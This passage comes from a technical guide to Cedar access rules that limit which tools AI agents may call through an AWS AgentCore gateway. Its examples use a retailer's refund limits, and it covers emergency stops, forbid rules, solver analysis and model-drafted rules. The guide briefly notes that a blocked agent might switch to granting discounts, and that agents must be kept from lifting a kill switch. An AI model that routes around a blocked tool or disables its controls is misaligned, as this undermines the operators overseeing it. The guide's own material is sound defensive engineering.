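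  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-1:111122223333:gateway/support"
);

forbid(principal, action, resource);
```

The retailer could also stop refunds by deleting the clerks' and supervisors' permits, but someone would then have to put both back exactly as they were. A temporary forbid leaves the permits unchanged, so they apply again once the retailer removes the forbid.

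To deal with the double payments, the retailer should block only `process_refund`, so that staff can still look up orders. AgentCore would then leave the tool out of every agent's list, since no call to it could succeed. Uppala's experiments with hidden tools suggest that a weak model might try another tool instead. For example, a supervisor's agent might give discounts instead of refunds, so somebody should watch the discount calls while refunds are blocked.

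It helps to write emergency rules in advance but keep them out of the set that goes live. AWS's sample code puts the emergency forbid for refunds in the same collection as the refund permit, then runs a loop that installs everything in the collection. According to a comment in the code, the forbid can be enabled or disabled as needed, but the loop has no option to skip it, so a team that copied the code would block all refunds from the first day.

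The retailer should rehearse the stop on a test gateway and time it. Redpanda warns that there can be a short delay before a saved rule takes effect, and other products may have one too. The stop won't block anything if the engine is in log-only mode, and it can't recall a refund that the gateway has already passed to the tool.

An agent must not be able to lift the stop. Redpanda's platform has built-in forbids that prevent every agent from lifting a kill switch or changing API keys, even if another rule permits it. Customers can't edit these forbids. On AgentCore, the retailer can withhold from the agent any tool or AWS credentials that could change the rules.

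### Pairing a permit with a forbid

*Why Cedar Policies Matter for Your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* (Conijn, 2026), a tutorial from the consultancy Xebia, uses both a permit and a forbid to enforce the same limit. The example agent approves expenses with three tools, one for each range of amounts. A permit allows `approve_small` for amounts below $50, and a forbid blocks the same tool for amounts of $50 or more. Default deny would already refuse the larger amounts, but Conijn adds the forbid in case another rule accidentally permits them.

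The pair is harmless there because nobody has a reason to approve $60 with a tool made for smaller amounts. Larger expenses have their own tools. The retailer, however, has one refund tool for both clerks and supervisors. If it copied the pattern for the clerks' limit, it might add this forbid:

```
forbid(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools___process_refund",
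  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-1:111122223333:gateway/support"
)
when {
  context.input.amount >= 200
};
```

| Refund | Clerk, before and after | Supervisor before | Supervisor after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $199 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| $200 | Deny | Allow | Deny |
| $999 | Deny | Allow | Deny |

The forbid changes nothing for clerks, but supervisors can no longer issue refunds of $200 or more. Their permit is still in the engine, passes validation and contains `< 1000`. If the retailer also paired the supervisors' permit with its own forbid, the result would be the same, because the forbid with the lower limit applies to everyone.

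Adding a role test fixes this:

```
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "clerk" &&
  context.input.amount >= 200
};
```

Naming the clerks in the forbid is better than writing "unless the caller is a supervisor". With that exception, the forbid would also apply to every role the retailer creates later, so the regional managers' new permit would have no effect above $199.

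Even the corrected forbid can block the wrong person. Some login servers send all of a user's roles in one claim, such as `clerk supervisor`, and a rule checks whether that text contains a given role. If a clerk becomes a supervisor and keeps her old role, both permits apply to her and would give her a $1,000 limit, but the clerks' forbid also applies and lowers it to $200.

The corrected pair limits the harm from a mistaken permit. The holiday permit would have let clerks refund any amount, and the $5,000 forbid would still have allowed a refund of $4,999. A forbid on clerks' refunds at $200 would have kept that limit in place despite the mistake. This protection is most useful when several teams add permits to one engine without reading each other's rules.

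The forbid puts the clerks' limit in a second rule. To raise the limit to $250, the retailer must edit both rules, and if it edits only one, clerks still can't refund $200. The approval permit also stops working unless the forbid has an exception for approved refunds. With five permits and one team, the retailer would do better to keep the clerks' limit in the permit and compare each new permit with the existing ones before release. AWS Greenlight, described in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026), can do part of that comparison.

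### How forbids fail silently

A spelling mistake in a forbid can stop the rule from blocking anything. Every ordinary call still works, so nobody has a reason to check the rule until a harmful call gets through. The same mistake in a permit is noticed sooner, because calls that should go through are refused and someone complains.

Cedar's documentation gives the example of a rule for the type `Uzer` instead of `User`. The rule never matches, so it has no effect on any decision. Validation against the schema catches that mistake, as well as misspelled tool and argument names. It doesn't catch a misspelled value, such as `clerck`, because any text is a valid role. It also can't check which claims a token will carry, so `principal.hasTag("rolle")` passes validation and is false for everyone.

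Even with a mathematical proof, a rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another. CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese trade report, quotes the analyst Frank Dickson on this limit of Greenlight's proofs.

Some mistakes show up only on certain calls. One Cloud Please describes a permit that allows logins from the main site or by a special emergency account. The emergency account's field name has a typo. Cedar doesn't evaluate the right-hand side of `||` when the left-hand side is true, so logins from the main site work, and the typo causes an error only when somebody needs the emergency account. The same typo would be harder to notice in a forbid. Suppose a forbid covers refunds that are at least $5,000 or flagged as fraud, and the name of the fraud field is wrong. It would block a $6,000 test refund but never a smaller refund flagged as fraud. AgentCore's validator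 would reject the misspelled field, but not every system that uses Cedar requires validation.

### When a forbid reads a missing value

If a forbid rule reads a missing value, it causes an error and Cedar skips the rule, so any matching permit lets the call through. Cedar's security guide warns about this behaviour, and the source code of Cedar 4.11.0 has no other setting for handling errors.

The retailer's 90-day limit shows how to close this gap. Suppose an interceptor looks up each order and writes its age in days into an optional argument, `verified_age`. The table compares three versions of the forbid on Cedar and on an engine that, like Redpanda's, refuses the call when a forbid errors. All three allow a 30-day-old order and block a 120-day-old one, so they differ only when the interceptor fails to supply the age.

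| Condition in the forbid | Age missing, on Cedar | Age missing, where errors deny |
|---|---|---|
| `when { context.input.verified_age > 90 }` | Not blocked | Blocked |
| `when { context.input has verified_age && context.input.verified_age > 90 }` | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| `unless { context.input has verified_age && context.input.verified_age <= 90 }` | Blocked | Blocked |

AgentCore's validator rejects the version in the top row. The middle row adds the missing check and passes validation, but it still lets through an order of unknown age. The `unless` version blocks every order that the interceptor hasn't shown to be recent enough.

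Denying on errors can also block access that a rule wasn't meant to block. Redpanda describes a forbid that hides agents tagged as confidential. If the rule reads the tag without first checking that it exists, every untagged agent causes an error, so the rule hides those agents too. Redpanda rejects such a rule when somebody saves it. But it doesn't recheck stored rules after a schema change, so an old rule can start causing errors and keep causing them until somebody submits its text again.

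Default deny can hide a broken forbid during testing. If a supervisor asks for a $6,000 refund, the engine denies it whether or not the $5,000 forbid works, because no permit covers the call. The tester should check that the engine reports the forbid as the reason for the denial. In a test environment, the retailer can also add a permit with no refund limit and confirm that the forbid still blocks the call.

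### Other ways to rank rules

The documentation for Rustberg, a project that controls access to data tables with Cedar, recommends starting with a rule that denies everything:

```
forbid(principal, action, resource)
unless {
    // Explicit permits below will override
    false
};
```

The exception's condition is `false`, so it never applies and the forbid covers every request. In Cedar, no permit can override a forbid, so the system would refuse everything. The comment would make sense in a system that ranked its rules differently.

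**First match.** Ash, an Elixir application framework, runs a policy's checks in order and stops at the first one that decides the result, much as many firewalls do. With first match, the retailer could put the supervisors' permit above a general ban on refunds of $200 or more, and supervisors would keep their $1,000 limit. Exceptions are easy to write because each one only has to come before the ban. But a careless permit placed before the ban can also override it, so the auditor has to read every earlier rule to know whether a forbid holds.

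NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes a permission service that gives each Cedar rule an order number. The service groups rules by number and evaluates the lowest-numbered group first. If any rule in that group matches, the service decides the request without checking the higher-numbered groups. NVIDIA suggests putting emergency forbids in group 0 and general permits in group 10. If the retailer put its $5,000 forbid in group 10 and somebody put the holiday permit in group 0, a clerk could refund $6,000.

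Within a group, a forbid overrides a permit by default, but an administrator can reverse this for a type of resource. In NVIDIA's example, one rule forbids everyone from reading secret files and another permits Alice to read any file. Alice can read secret files only if the administrator has reversed the default. The text of the rules is the same either way, so an auditor also needs the order numbers and settings.

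NVIDIA's service also stores recent decisions and looks them up by principal, action and resource, a list that doesn't include the context. If the retailer supplied the refund amount as context, the service might reuse a stored Allow for $150 on a request for $6,000, even though a forbid covers the larger amount. Anyone planning to use the service for input conditions should test this first.

**Combining algorithms.** XACML, an older standard for access rules from the industry group OASIS, lets each policy choose how to combine its rules. Suppose a clerk's agent requests a $6,000 refund, which both the holiday permit and the $5,000 forbid cover:

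| XACML algorithm | Both rules match | The forbid causes an error |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Indeterminate |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit |
| First-applicable | Whichever rule comes first | Permit if the permit comes first, otherwise Indeterminate |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit |

XACML's deny-overrides algorithm is the closest to Cedar's rule, but it handles errors more cautiously. Cedar would skip the broken forbid and allow the refund. XACML returns Indeterminate, which the component that enforces decisions can treat as a refusal. Deny-unless-permit is less strict than its name suggests, because a single matching permit overrides every forbid. XACML policies can also contain other policies that use different algorithms, so an auditor must check the algorithm at each level.

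Cedar's single rule is less flexible, but an auditor can trust a forbid without checking order numbers, settings or earlier rules. Because an agent's rules may come from several teams, that is probably worth the extra work of writing exceptions into forbids.

### An owner's ceiling that agents' rules can only narrow

In all these schemes, one careless permit can undo a limit that exists only in another permit. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing the rules into two tiers. Whoever is responsible for the data writes the owner's rules, which set the most any agent may do. The people who build an agent can add rules for it, but those can only narrow what the owner allows. AWS's permissions boundaries set a similar maximum for people and programs in its cloud accounts.

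The design, from the software company Redpanda, can do more than allow or refuse a call. It can also hold a call for approval, narrow a database query, cap the number of records or remove fields from the answer. At each step it combines the restrictions from both tiers and keeps the strictest result. In one of the paper's examples, the owner lets agents list issues in a bug tracker, and the rules for one agent limit it further:

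| Part of the call | Owner's rules | This agent's rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which issues | Those matching query *q* | Those of team *t* | Those matching both |
| How many | At most *n* | At most 100 | The smaller of *n* and 100 |
| Which fields | *F*ₛ | *F*ₐ | Only fields in both lists |

If the agent's builders had written a cap of 10,000, it would have had no effect unless the owner's cap was higher still.

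Millstone and colleagues prove three results about the design. One is that the order of the rules doesn't affect the outcome. Another is that, once an owner's permit covers a call, adding a restriction can never give the agent more. The result that matters most for ownership is that an agent's rules can't exceed the owner's ceiling:

allowed by both tiers together ⊆ allowed by the owner's rules alone

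A call is denied by default, and only an owner's permit can make it eligible. An agent's rule can then only leave the result unchanged or make it stricter. The owner's rules alone would therefore allow any call that the two tiers allow together.

The results depend on five conditions:

| Condition | What could otherwise go wrong |
|---|---|
| The platform, not the agent, identifies which agent is calling, and every request and response passes through the check | The agent could escape its own rules and use everything the owner allows |
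| A call with no owner's permit is denied, and the rules, schema, login and trusted facts stay fixed during any comparison | A change elsewhere could widen access and look like the effect of the new restriction |
| Restrictions combine in a fixed way, and query filters must all hold even if the agent's query contains "or" | The agent's "or" could bring back records that a rule had excluded |
| Removing a field from an update leaves the stored value unchanged, and every limit on a number specifies which direction is stricter | A restriction could erase data or raise an amount |
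| Trusted facts stay fixed during a decision, a held call sends nothing, and approval covers only the exact call held | An approval could release a different call |

The paper explicitly excludes one kind of change from the second result, which is adding a permit to a tier that already has some. Within a tier, permits still combine as in Cedar, so a call needs only one of them. Suppose the owner lets agents read all European orders, a set *S*, and the support agent's own permit covers French orders, *A*₁. If its builders add a permit for German orders, *A*₂, then

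*S* ∩ *A*₁ ⊆ *S* ∩ (*A*₁ ∪ *A*₂) ⊆ *S*

The agent's own limit has widened, so it can read more than before, but the owner's ceiling still restricts it to European orders. A careless permit in the owner's tier is more serious because it raises the ceiling itself, so the owner still needs forbids for invariants. Millstone and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't correct an owner's rule that is valid but mistaken.

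AgentCore has no such tiers, since all the permits in an engine count equally. The retailer can get much of the same protection from a forbid with an exception:

```
forbid(
  principal,
  action,
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-1:111122223333:gateway/support"
)
unless {
  action in [
    AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools___get_order",
    AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools___update_address",
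    AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools___process_refund",
    AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools___apply_discount"
  ]
};
```

If *C* is the set of calls to the four listed tools, this forbid covers every call outside *C*. With no other forbids, the engine allows *P* ∩ *C*, so no permit can allow a call to an unlisted tool. A permit with an open action could no longer let supervisors export customers or use a newly registered gift-card tool. Each role still needs its permits, and the retailer must edit the list before agents can use another tool.

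This ceiling depends on controlling who can edit it. In Millstone and colleagues' design, an agent's builders can't change the owner's tier. But in a single engine, anyone who may delete rules could delete the forbid, so the retailer should require the data owner to approve any change to it.

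## Checking a rule set before it is enforced

The data owner who must approve a change to a forbid rule needs to know what the change will do. Before new rules affect any real call, the retailer can validate them against the schema, analyse them mathematically and run test calls through them. It can then try them in log-only mode.

### Validation against the schema

Cedar's validator compares every name and type in a rule with the schema, so it doesn't need a request. Suppose somebody makes one of these mistakes in the clerks' refund permit:

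| Mistake | Validator's result |
|---|---|
| `SupportTools__process_refund`, with two underscores | Rejected, because no such tool exists |
| `context.input.amount < "200"` | Rejected, because it compares a number with text |
| `context.input.reason != ""` without a `has` test | Rejected, because the reason may be missing |
| `principal.getTag("role") == "clerck"` | Accepted |
| `context.input.amount < 2000` | Accepted |

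The last two pass because both values have the right type.

AgentCore runs this check whenever somebody creates or changes a rule. AWS's *Policy create and update* shows that the service first replies with the status `CREATING` and then checks the rule. If no gateway has the tool the rule names, the status becomes `CREATE_FAILED`. A release script should therefore wait for `ACTIVE`, because if it stopped at the first reply, it could report success for a forbid rule that never took effect.

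The same page has a sample forbid rule that uses `context.amount`. AgentCore puts a tool's arguments in `context.input`, so a real gateway should reject this rule, although the page shows it becoming active.

A change to a tool can also break rules that used to be valid. If a developer changes the type of `amount` from `integer` to `number`, `<` no longer works on it. Both refund permits and the $5,000 forbid would then cause errors, so staff couldn't issue refunds and the forbid would no longer guard against a careless new permit. The retailer should validate all its rules again whenever a tool's arguments change.

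Validation is optional in some other systems. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* describes an add-on for an agent-building framework. The add-on can generate a schema from the agent's tool definitions, but only if the developer passes them in.

### How a solver checks every possible call

Validation checks names and types. A team can find out which calls a rule allows by using the open-source tools that AWS announced in *Introducing Cedar Analysis* in June 2025. These tools translate rules into a logical formula and pass it to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

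For a caller with role *r* and a refund of amount *a*, the conditions of the clerks' permit become

*r* = "clerk" ∧ *a* > 0 ∧ *a* < 200

To check whether the permit can allow a call, the tool uses the solver to look for values that satisfy the formula. The solver might return a clerk and a refund of $1. If somebody had typed `< 0` instead of `< 200`, no number would satisfy both tests, and the solver would prove that the permit never allows a call.

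*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) follows one such check from start to finish. A permit lets users of a learning platform take level 100 computer science courses. The solver makes up a course with those properties, and the tool turns the result into a sample request in which Alice takes a course called "Lean 101". The developer can then read an ordinary request instead of a formula.

Torlak describes five questions that an AWS service answers in this way. Let *A* and *B* be the sets of calls that two rule sets allow:

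| Question | In symbols | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule set refuse everything? | *A* = ∅ | Confirm that the emergency stop covers every tool |
| Does it allow everything? | *A* = all calls | Find a permit with no real limit |
| Does the second set allow every call that the first allows? | *A* ⊆ *B* | Check that the rules stay within a written limit |
| Do both sets allow the same calls? | *A* = *B* | Confirm that tidying the rules changed nothing |
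| Do the sets have no calls in common? | *A* ∩ *B* = ∅ | Confirm that the rules allow no refund of $5,000 or more |

Torlak proved in Lean that the tool's answers are correct as long as the solver is. If the tool finds no counterexample, none exists, and any counterexample it returns is a request that really breaks the property. The proofs took 505 hours, compared with 158 for the software, and caught subtle bugs in the translation. The tool found possible mistakes in three of eight sample applications, and the median query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve, so a team could easily run it on every change.

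The tools can't analyse temporal conditions, so the retailer should keep its temporal rules in a separate file and analyse the rest.

### Mistakes that analysis finds

AWS gives several examples of rules that look reasonable but don't work. One is a refund permit meant for Gold or Platinum customers. Its author joined the two tests with `&&`, so a customer's tier would have to be both:

```
principal.hasTag("customer_tier") &&
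principal.getTag("customer_tier") == "Gold" &&
principal.getTag("customer_tier") == "Platinum"
```

The solver can't find a string that equals both, so the permit allows nothing. The author should have joined the two tier tests with `||` and put parentheses around the pair. Without parentheses, the `hasTag` check would apply only to the Gold test, and the validator would reject the rule.

Another permit allows a bulk discount if the quantity is at least 100, or less than 100, or the customer is Platinum. Every quantity passes one of the first two tests, so every customer gets the discount.

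AWS also shows a forbid that cancels a permit. The permit lets Gold customers process refunds under $100, and the forbid stops Gold and Platinum customers from processing refunds under $500. Since the forbid covers every call the permit covers, the permit has no effect.

These checks find permits that allow everything or nothing, but a permit that does neither can still be badly wrong. If the bulk discount had required a quantity of at least 100 or less than 99, it would pass the check but refuse orders of exactly 99 items. AWS's *class PolicyValidationMode* includes a sample permit that allows every tool to every user who isn't suspended. It doesn't allow everything, because it excludes suspended users, but at the retailer it would let viewers export the customer list.

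The same is true of forbids. The retailer's copied forbid blocks all refunds of $200 or more, but supervisors can still refund $199, so a search for cancelled permits doesn't report the forbid.

### Comparing the old rules with the new ones

A comparison of two versions catches the copied forbid, because it shows that the new rules allow fewer refunds. AWS's tool gives one of four results for each tool that the rules cover:

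| Result | Meaning | Change to the retailer's refund rules |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Both versions allow the same calls | Splitting one permit into two without changing its effect |
| More permissive | The new version allows everything the old one did, and more | Adding the holiday permit |
| Less permissive | The new version allows only some of what the old one did | Adding the copied forbid |
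| Incomparable | Each version allows calls that the other refuses | Raising clerks' limit to $250 and lowering supervisors' to $900 |

Making the two changes in the last row separately helps, because the reviewer then sees one "more permissive" result and one "less permissive" result and can check each against what the retailer intended.

Comparison is especially useful for edits to exceptions, which are easy to misread. In an example from AWS, a permit allows bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless the order contains limited-edition products. Somebody adds a condition to the exception, so that it applies only if the quantity is also above 200. The rule now has more conditions and looks stricter. For quantity *q*, with *L* meaning that the order contains limited-edition products, the versions are

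before: *q* ≥ 50 ∧ ¬*L*

after: *q* ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(*L* ∧ *q* > 200)

The new version also allows discounts on limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items. For example, an order of 73 items now gets the discount, which the old rule refused. The tool reports that the new refund rules are equivalent to the old ones and the new discount rules are more permissive.

Rewriting rules only to make them easier to read can still change what they allow. In an example from *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, a photo-sharing application has one permit that lets people view their own photos and any public image. A developer splits it into a permit for owners, a permit for image files and a forbid on private photos. Comparing the two versions shows that the new rules are less permissive, because the forbid also stops owners from viewing their own private photos. Moving the privacy test into an `unless` clause on the permit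 for image files makes the two versions equivalent.

A "more permissive" result doesn't show how large the change is. The clerks' limit could have risen by $1 or disappeared. The retailer can find out by writing its refund limits as a separate reference policy, used only for checking, and testing whether the live rules stay within it, which is the *A* ⊆ *B* question. With the holiday permit in place, the solver would return a counterexample such as a clerk's $200 refund with the reason "holiday return".

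### Whether the tools report an unused forbid

The retailer's $5,000 forbid rule doesn't change any decision today, so an analysis tool might flag it as redundant and a developer might then delete it.

The open-source tool probably wouldn't report a forbid that default deny makes unnecessary. Its published checks cover only permits that another permit makes unnecessary, permits with impossible conditions, permits that a forbid cancels, and rule sets that refuse every call of a particular kind.

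AgentCore's behaviour is less clear, because AWS says that attaching rules to a gateway fails if the analysis finds redundant ones but doesn't say whether an unused forbid counts as redundant. PolicyLayer, a vendor, lists the findings that AgentCore can return for rules it has drafted. The closest is `DENY_NONE`, which presumably describes a forbid that matches no calls. The $5,000 forbid does match calls, but only ones that no permit allows. The retailer can find out whether AgentCore rejects the forbid by adding it to a test engine in strict mode, which rejects a rule if the analysis finds any problem. AWS's other mode ignores all findings, so a team that uses it should run the open-source analysis separately.

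The retailer can also compare its rules with and without a particular forbid. The result should be "equivalent" for the $5,000 forbid. If it is also "equivalent" for a forbid that should block something today, such as the one on a suspended clerk, that forbid is broken.

### A table of test calls

Test calls are easier for the owner of a business rule to read than formulas. For refunds, the retailer can test each role just below and exactly at each limit:

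| Refund | Viewer | Clerk | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $199 | Deny | Allow | Allow |
| $200 | Deny | Deny | Allow |
| $999 | Deny | Deny | Allow |
| $1,000 | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| $5,000 | Deny | Deny | Deny |

The engine should allow four of the 15 calls. The expected answers should come from whoever owns the refund policy. If a developer worked them out from the rules, the tests would repeat any mistake in the rules.

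AWS has published a sample release pipeline that runs tests like these. Each test is a file containing one request, and the team puts it in a folder called `ALLOW` or `DENY`. A script validates the rules, sends each request to Cedar and reports whether the decision matches the folder. The retailer would put four files in `ALLOW` and 11 in `DENY`.

The table catches some mistakes that validation misses:

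| Mistake | Test calls that give the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Clerks' limit written as `<= 200` | Clerk, $200 |
| Clerks' limit written as `< 20000` | Clerk, $200, $999 and $1,000 |
| No role test in the clerks' permit | Viewer, $199 |
| Forbid on all refunds of $200 or more | Supervisor, $200 and $999 |
| Holiday permit added | None |
| $5,000 forbid deleted | None |

The tests miss the holiday permit because none of the 15 calls gives "holiday return" as its reason. Somebody would have to think of that case to add a test for it, whereas comparing the two versions finds it automatically.

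A test can also show what a rule does when its description is in doubt. A sample rule from Strands Agents permits `send_email` while `call_count` is less than 5. According to a comment, the rule allows four calls and refuses the fifth. But only successful calls increase the counter, so if it starts at zero, it is at 4 when the fifth call arrives, and the rule allows that call too.

### Testing a forbid that no permit reaches

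The three $5,000 calls in the table don't test the forbid, because default deny refuses them anyway. To test it, the retailer needs an engine that contains the forbid and one deliberately broad permit:

```
permit(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools___process_refund",
  resource
);
```

Now the result depends on the forbid, which should also block refunds of zero or less:

| Refund | Forbid works | Forbid is missing |
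|---|---|---|
| −$50 | Deny | Allow |
| $0 | Deny | Allow |
| $1 | Allow | Allow |
| $4,999 | Allow | Allow |
| $5,000 | Deny | Allow |

The calls for $1 and $4,999 check that the forbid doesn't block too much. AgentCore's strict mode may reject the broad permit if somebody adds it before the forbid, because the permit allows every refund. This test is simpler to run in Cedar's command-line program, which decides sample requests without calling any tool, so nobody can receive a real refund and the forbid can still name the production gateway.

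The broad permit also makes a stronger proof possible. Let *R* be all possible refund calls and *F* the calls that the forbid covers. With the broad permit, the engine allows *R* \ *F*. Any other set of refund permits covers some set *P* within *R*, so

*P* \ *F* ⊆ *R* \ *F*

If the solver proves that every refund in *R* \ *F* is above zero and below $5,000, no permit rule added later can allow a refund outside those limits while the forbid rule stays in place.

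### Rules that a language model drafts

AgentCore can also draft rules from plain English. According to AWS, a model writes a candidate rule, and the service validates it against the schema. The service then uses automated reasoning to check for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy, and uses any errors to guide corrections. But these checks don't compare the rule with the user's sentence, so if the model turned "under $200" into `< 2000`, the rule would pass.

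Models now make few mistakes in Cedar's syntax, but they often get the meaning wrong. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, gave models 375 written requirements and checked whether the resulting rules allowed and refused the right calls:

| Model | Valid Cedar | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% |

Both models allowed too much access more often than too little. GPT-6 Astra failed 35.7% of the checks for excess access and 20.3% of the checks for missing access. Claude Opus 5 failed 39.6% and 12.4%, respectively.

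One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. Finance managers may issue payments only during business hours, and only for approved invoices. If the request comes from the corporate network, the invoice doesn't need approval. A natural way to write this is one permit for approved invoices during business hours and another for requests from the corporate network:

| Business hours? | Corporate network? | Invoice approved? | Requirement | Two permits |
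|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Allow | Allow |
| Yes | No | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| Yes | No | No | Deny | Deny |
| No | Yes | Yes or no | Deny | Allow |
| No | No | Yes or no | Deny | Deny |

The network exception should remove only the need for approval, but the second permit also removes the limit on hours. Both permits are valid, and neither is unnecessary or impossible, so general checks find nothing wrong. A single permit can express the requirement if it tests the role and these conditions:

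```
context.isBusinessHours &&
(context.onCorporateNetwork || resource.invoice.status == "approved")
```

Alternatively, the company could keep both permits and forbid all payments outside business hours.

### Checking a draft against the requirements

To catch this kind of mistake, a tool needs a separate statement of what the rules should allow. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, present a system that builds one before any model writes the final rules. It consists of floors and ceilings. A floor is a set of calls that the rules must allow, and a ceiling is the most they may allow. For each kind of call,

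floor ⊆ allowed ⊆ ceiling

At the retailer, one floor would contain clerks' refunds from $1 to $199, and another would contain supervisors' refunds from $1 to $999. If the written policy lists everyone who may give refunds, the ceiling is those two floors combined, and the rules must match it exactly. If the list is incomplete, the rules may also allow some other calls. When the policy doesn't specify whether the list is complete, AutoCedar refers the question to a reviewer, either a person or another model.

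AutoCedar first splits the requirements into sentences. A model proposes a schema, works out which calls each sentence affects and writes each condition as a small piece of Cedar. The reviewer approves the pieces one at a time, next to the original sentences. The software then calculates the floors and ceilings and locks them, so that the model can't change them to fit its answer.

Next, the model writes the rules, and a solver checks them against each floor and ceiling. If the rules allow too much, the system instructs the model to tighten them and includes a call that they wrongly allow. If they allow too little, it instructs the model to loosen them. By default, the system stops after 20 failed attempts.

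Vatsa and colleagues demonstrate this with an application for sharing an album. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. When the researchers deleted the embargo rule, the solver returned a case in which the producer downloaded an embargoed track.

They also compared AutoCedar with the same model, GPT-6-Luna, writing the rules directly:

| Test | Direct drafting | AutoCedar |
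|---|---|---|
| Rules matched an independent reference policy, out of 200 | 132 | 178 |
| Generated schema could express the request, out of 316 | 253 | 270 |
| Rules then decided the request correctly | 109 | 268 |

The 200 reference policies came from structured specifications, and a model then rewrote each specification in plain English. The resulting requirements are clearer than most real documents. The 316 requests came from requirements for course registration, conference management and health care.

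AutoCedar also solved all 221 tasks in another benchmark, but those tasks supplied the schema and the floors and ceilings. The result shows that a model can meet a fixed target with a solver's help, but it doesn't show that AutoCedar can find the right target.

*RAISE* gives further evidence that counterexamples help. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model the researchers had trained on Cedar, got 42.9% of the 375 policies right on its first attempt. When they told it only that its policy had failed, a second attempt raised this to 45.3%. Describing the failed checks and giving counterexamples raised it to 64.0%. A team that uses a model to draft rules should therefore give it the solver's counterexample instead of just asking it to try again.

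Zhou and colleagues also used the solver's feedback during training, so that the model would need less help later. This raised the small model's first-attempt score to 46.9%, higher than either larger model's. The small model improved much more when it was trained on one imaginary organisation's rules. After 1,024 examples with the same schema, it solved 94.9% of 256 new cases, compared with 7.8% before.

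These scores depend on how AutoCedar interpreted the requirements, because it produced the checks for *RAISE*. The researchers reviewed only a sample of those checks. Some policies may have failed because a check was wrong, and the trained models may have learned to interpret ambiguous sentences as AutoCedar does.

### Mistakes left for a human reviewer

AutoCedar completed 197 of the 200 cases with reference policies, and every completed policy passed its own checks. Nineteen of these policies were still wrong. The solver had correctly proved that they met their floors and ceilings, but in each case a floor or ceiling was itself wrong. In 17 of the 19, a floor required access that the reference policy denied.

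Vatsa and colleagues point out that joining together the floors AutoCedar calculates would already produce a rule set that passes all its checks. The reviewer therefore largely decides what the rules will allow when approving the small pieces, and later drafting can't correct a mistake in those pieces. The experiments didn't test how well human reviewers catch such mistakes.

Some of these mistakes begin in the schema. In the album application, a model could give each user a role and let anyone with the role "band member" download an album's tracks. Members of other bands could then download them too, although the requirement covered only members of that album's band. To enforce the requirement, the schema has to connect the album to its band and the band to its members. Once a reviewer approves the simpler schema, no later check can find the error.

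Others come from a single word. "The producer may also download any track" could mean that being the producer is enough, or that the person must be both a band member and the producer. The word "also" suggests the first reading, but someone has to confirm it.

A reviewer should also look for actions that the document doesn't mention, because AutoCedar creates no floor or ceiling for them. If the retailer's document covered only refunds and the model added a permit for `export_customers`, the rules would still pass. The retailer can prevent this by adding an empty ceiling for every tool that the document leaves out.

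Even "clerks may give refunds under $200" is ambiguous, because the limit could apply to each call, each order or each customer. The permit rule for clerks applies the limit to each call, and a solver can prove that it does so for every amount. If the finance department meant $200 per order, a clerk could break its policy with two $150 refunds on the same order, even though the rules had passed validation, analysis and all 15 test calls. The reviewer can find out which limit the department meant by asking whether it would accept those two refunds.

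## Keeping and releasing the rules for each environment

Once the reviewer and the finance department agree on what the refund limit means, the retailer has to install the rule without disrupting live refunds. Software teams usually run three copies of a system. Developers try out ideas in development, the team rehearses each release in staging, and customers use production. The retailer should give each copy its own gateway and policy engine.

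### Why environments shouldn't share an engine

A developer who wants to try every tool may write a permit that doesn't restrict the action. AWS has a sample like this for its CDK, a library for defining cloud resources in code, and labels it as for development. Separate engines for development and production keep such a permit from applying to production, as it would in a shared engine if its author forgot to name the development gateway.

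Environments that share an engine also interfere with each other in less obvious ways. The engine's schema has to cover the tools of all its gateways, which is a problem when staging has a new version of `process_refund` whose amount has a different type. Changing a temporal rule also ends every open session on the engine, so an experiment in staging could reset the clerks' daily totals in production.

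Ideally, each environment also has its own AWS account. A rule's name must be unique within the account, according to the reference for CloudFormation, AWS's service for creating resources from templates. Three engines in one account therefore couldn't each have a rule called `refund_clerk`. Separate accounts also make it easier to keep developers' credentials out of production.

An alternative is to use one rule set everywhere and check the environment in a condition. A sample rule from Strands Agents permits the `deploy` tool when the environment isn't `production`. If nobody supplies an environment, the sample code sets it to `unknown`, so the rule permits the call. A rule that permitted `deploy` only in `staging` would not. Even if the condition is correct, a mistaken edit to the shared rule set takes effect in every environment at once.

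### One source with a few parameters

*Environment Agnostic Policy Enforcement*, an article by the vendor hoop.dev, argues that rules should be identical in every environment because separate rule sets tend to drift apart. If the retailer maintained three sets by hand, somebody would eventually correct a rule in production and forget staging. The staging tests would then pass against rules that production no longer used.

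The usual answer is to write each rule once and leave blanks for the values that differ. A script fills in the blanks for each environment, and nobody edits the results by hand. The clerks' permit becomes:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"${gateway_arn}"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
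  principal.getTag("role") == "clerk" &&
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.input.amount < ${clerk_limit}
};
```

The retailer can keep everything in one small repository, a folder whose full history a version-control program such as Git records:

```
support-agent-rules/
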